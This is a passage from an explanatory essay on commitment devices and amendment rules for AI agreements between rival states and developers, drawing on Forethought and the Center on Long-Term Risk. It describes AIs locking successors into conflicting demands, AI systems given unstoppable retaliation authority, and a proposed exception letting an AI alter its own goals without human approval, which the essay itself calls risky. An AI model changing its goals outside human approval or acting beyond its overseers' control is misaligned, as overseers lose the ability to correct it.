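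| **99%** | 879 | 9% |

Both countries would accept an even split as long as neither had more than about a 92 per cent chance of winning. Beyond that, the favourite would demand more than half.

Suppose the chances are even today and next year's news will make one country or the other a 90 per cent favourite. Either way, the surplus will fall from 9,800 to about 6,000. More generally, Forethought shows that waiting cannot raise the expected surplus if both countries have the same information and update on it rationally. It concludes that both should want a deal as early as possible.

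A country on the verge of winning would have a strong reason to break the deal, and Forethought accepts that sanctions and a bad reputation would not stop it. The two countries could grow in step, so that neither could gain a decisive lead in a single move. Each could hand some authority to an AI system that would damage its own side if that side broke the deal. Or they could jointly build a military force under AI systems that would enforce only the agreement. Nobody has tested any of these options, and each country would have to verify that the other's system did what its owner claimed. Forethought is unsure that such a deal is possible, though "more hopeful than not".

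Its main reservation is that people may make enormous decisions before they understand them. In the 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in the country's wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums. A small group of insiders ended up with much of the wealth.

Forethought, mostly with private deals in mind, suggests capping what people can stake, perhaps at 10 per cent of their eventual claim. It also suggests letting an impartial judge cancel a deal if one party seriously misjudged it given what they could have known at the time, but not if they merely lost a fair bet.

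Such a clause would be hard to use between great powers, because the eventual winner would claim to have misjudged the deal and might be strong enough to intimidate the judge. The argument for making a deal early also doesn't apply to every part of a safety specification. Two rivals can agree on an even split because neither knows who will win. But ignorance doesn't help them design a safety test, and they would probably design a better one later.

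### Punishments that both sides would rather waive

Unanimity also fails when both sides want the same bad amendment. This can happen after one of them has broken the agreement.

Suppose A and B agree that whoever exceeds a training limit must switch off its chips for a year. The violator would lose 5 from the shutdown, and the other side would lose 1 because they do business with each other. Exceeding the limit is worth 3, so under the agreement's terms a violator ends up 2 worse off.

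Suppose A exceeds the limit anyway. The shutdown can't undo the breach, and cancelling it would save the two sides 6 in total. If they share this saving equally, A pays B 2 and keeps its chips running, which leaves each side 3 better off than with the shutdown. But A has gained 3 from the breach and paid only 2. A can predict this before it decides, so the threat of a shutdown does not deter it.

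B could preserve the deterrent by insisting on a payment of more than 3, but A has little reason to pay that much if it thinks B will settle for less. If carrying out the punishment hurts B badly enough, B may waive it without any payment. An unamendable punishment avoids this, because A knows that B can't accept a settlement.

The same device could help a declining state. Fearon observes that if such a state could commit to fighting later rather than accepting its rival's increased demands, it would keep its bargaining power and wouldn't need to attack now. Forethought suggests giving AI systems the authority to retaliate even when retaliation no longer makes sense. It compares this to "Dead Hand", the Soviet system for automatic nuclear retaliation, but expects AI could match its response to the size of the breach.

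A punishment that nobody can cancel also goes ahead after a false report. If inspectors wrongly report a breach in 5 per cent of years, the two sides lose an average of 0.3 a year to the shutdown. They could accept that loss if the agreement were worth 4 a year to them, as restraint is in the prisoner's dilemma table, but not if the punishment were a race with a high chance of catastrophe.

Another solution is a punishment that somebody wants to collect. The Philippine smokers who failed their test lost their deposits to charity. If A had to pay 5 to a charity, the charity would not accept 2 instead. A payment only moves money, so cancelling it creates no saving for the parties to share. The argument for an unamendable punishment is therefore strongest when the punishment destroys something. Developers within one country can usually rely on a court to collect a payment, but hostile governments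 can't, so they have to threaten each other with punishments that hurt both sides.

### Two locks that cannot both hold

If one party can gain by binding itself, so can the other, and they may bind themselves to incompatible demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies conflict between powerful AI systems, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. Because each AI needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in their demands before either finds out, leaving them with demands that total 120 per cent.

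Suppose two AIs are dividing a resource worth 10. If neither locks in a demand, they get 5 each. If only one locks in a demand for 6, the other accepts 4 because that is better than a conflict. If both do, the conflict leaves them with nothing. Each AI does better on average by locking in its demand if it thinks there is less than a 20 per cent chance that the other has already done so. If the demand is for 9 instead of 6, that threshold rises to 80 per cent. An AI will therefore accept a higher risk of conflict when it can gain more by going first.

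Governments could make the same mistake. Suppose two of them are negotiating over a joint board of AI inspectors. Each might accept half the seats, but each then passes an unamendable law that ends its participation unless it gets 60 per cent.

An AI could try to avoid the clash by promising to drop its demand if the other AI had made an incompatible one. But the Center on Long-Term Risk points out that the other AI could exploit this promise by making a high demand, so each may prefer to keep its demand unconditional.

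The organisation instead proposes what it calls safe Pareto improvements, changes to how the parties bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. The parties can disagree about what division is fair and still benefit, because they keep their original demands and reduce the damage if those demands clash.

One version is a renegotiation program. Each party follows its original strategy unless this leads to a conflict and the other party is also using such a program. In that case, each proposes a less destructive alternative, and they adopt it if their proposals match. In the Center's example, A demands 50 per cent and B demands 80 per cent. B sets off a doomsday device if they don't renegotiate, whereas renegotiation leaves them still fighting for control but without either using one.

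A surrogate goal gives an extortionist something less harmful to threaten. For example, a developer could make its AI care as much about the deletion of a worthless file as about a power cut at a hospital. An extortionist could then threaten the file and expect the same chance of getting paid. If the AI refused and the extortionist carried out the threat, the hospital would still have power.

Both versions make a clash less harmful, so they might encourage the parties to demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects each party to join only if joining doesn't reward the other for demanding more, and it is still working out how to ensure this. The parties also have to agree on the same improvement. Surrogate goals may work only if an AI adopts them before it makes other bargaining commitments, which is a reason to bind an AI to the remedy early and leave its demands open until later.

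A strict safety rule could accidentally prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. For example, if developers forbid an AI ever to change its goals without human approval, it could not adopt one during a war that made it impossible to reach any humans. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests an exception for that case. But letting an AI change its own goals when nobody is available to object is obviously risky, and developers may reasonably prefer the stricter rule.

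Governments willing to negotiate can take a simpler precaution by agreeing that neither side's lock will take effect until both sides have inspected both locks. This prevents an accidental clash, but it won't stop a government that wants the advantage of going first.

### Which temptation each amendment rule stops

Most parts of a specification will need an amendment procedure. The best procedure depends on why people are likely to want a bad amendment.

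| Amendment rule | Temptation it stops | Temptation it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| **Delay** | An immediate or brief gain | A lasting gain, such as a permanent lead |
| **Supermajority** | A gain for a bare majority | A gain for nearly everyone who votes |
| **Unanimity** | One party's wish to exploit its new strength | A gain that all the signatories share |
| **Escape clause with an outside judge** | A false claim of emergency | Pressure on the judge |
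| **Expiry date** | Keeping a bad rule because it benefits its authors | Racing for advantage before the end |

Delaying when an amendment takes effect works well against present bias. In the earlier example, the tempted person valued yielding at 1 when the gain of 6 was immediate, but at −2 when it was still a day away. That person would approve an amendment with those payoffs if it took effect at once, but reject it if it took effect after a delay. If the gain were 12, the person would approve it either way. The delay therefore blocks the bad amendment and allows the good one without anyone having to judge them.

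Delay is also the protection to which Waldron's objection to constitutional precommitment doesn't apply, because a lasting majority still gets its way. But delay holds up urgent corrections, and a developer could avoid the wait by announcing an amendment every month in case one proves useful. North Korea did something similar when it revived its old notice of withdrawal. A notice should therefore lapse if the developer doesn't use it promptly.

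A government can get around a supermajority rule by changing who votes. South Africa's constitution once required a two-thirds vote of both houses of parliament, sitting together, to remove the voting rights of Coloured citizens in the Cape. The government did not have the votes, so in 1955 it used an ordinary majority to enlarge the Senate from 48 members to 89 and filled it with supporters. It won the two-thirds vote the following year. The signatories to an AI agreement would have to protect the membership of the voting body as strictly as the specification itself.

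A unanimity rule gives every signatory a veto, which protects a signatory that has fallen behind, at least until a stronger one threatens it. The rule also lets any signatory demand something in return for its vote. Suppose five developers would each gain 4 from correcting a faulty test. The last one to agree could demand almost all of the 16 that the others stand to gain. They might fail to reach a deal and keep a test that all five know is faulty.

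An escape clause allows a specific exception while leaving the rule in place. In *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification*, Halac and Yared (2020) return to the problem of the biased but well-informed party, but let somebody check its information at a cost. If the cost is low enough, the best rule is a limit with an escape clause. The party can do as it likes below the limit, and to go further it can ask for an inspection and then do whatever the facts justify. The developer with a θ of 1.5 could ask for an inspection and get its full 60 per cent. If the cost is higher, the best rule may require checking only for a middle range of actions.

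World trade rules already work roughly like this. Beshkar and Bond (2017), in *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*, describe how governments can set any tariff below a negotiated cap but must show that circumstances justify a higher one. Lohmann's override for central banks lets the government decide whether there is an emergency, and discourages false claims by attaching a penalty to the override. Anthropic's old exception for competitors had neither protection, since the company judged its own case and faced no set penalty. An outside judge of AI emergencies would need access to a developer's secret work and an income independent of the developer.

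An expiry date forces people to reconsider a rule that might otherwise survive because it suits the companies that wrote it. But a good rule also lapses if nobody acts, as New START did. Forethought adds that rivals may race for a stronger bargaining position as the date approaches, which could cause the agreement to collapse early. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 has no expiry date. It provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be.

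Rivals can also keep an agreement from ending suddenly by renewing it early, as with the fixed-term locks on chips. If they renew a five-year agreement every year, it always has at least four years left.
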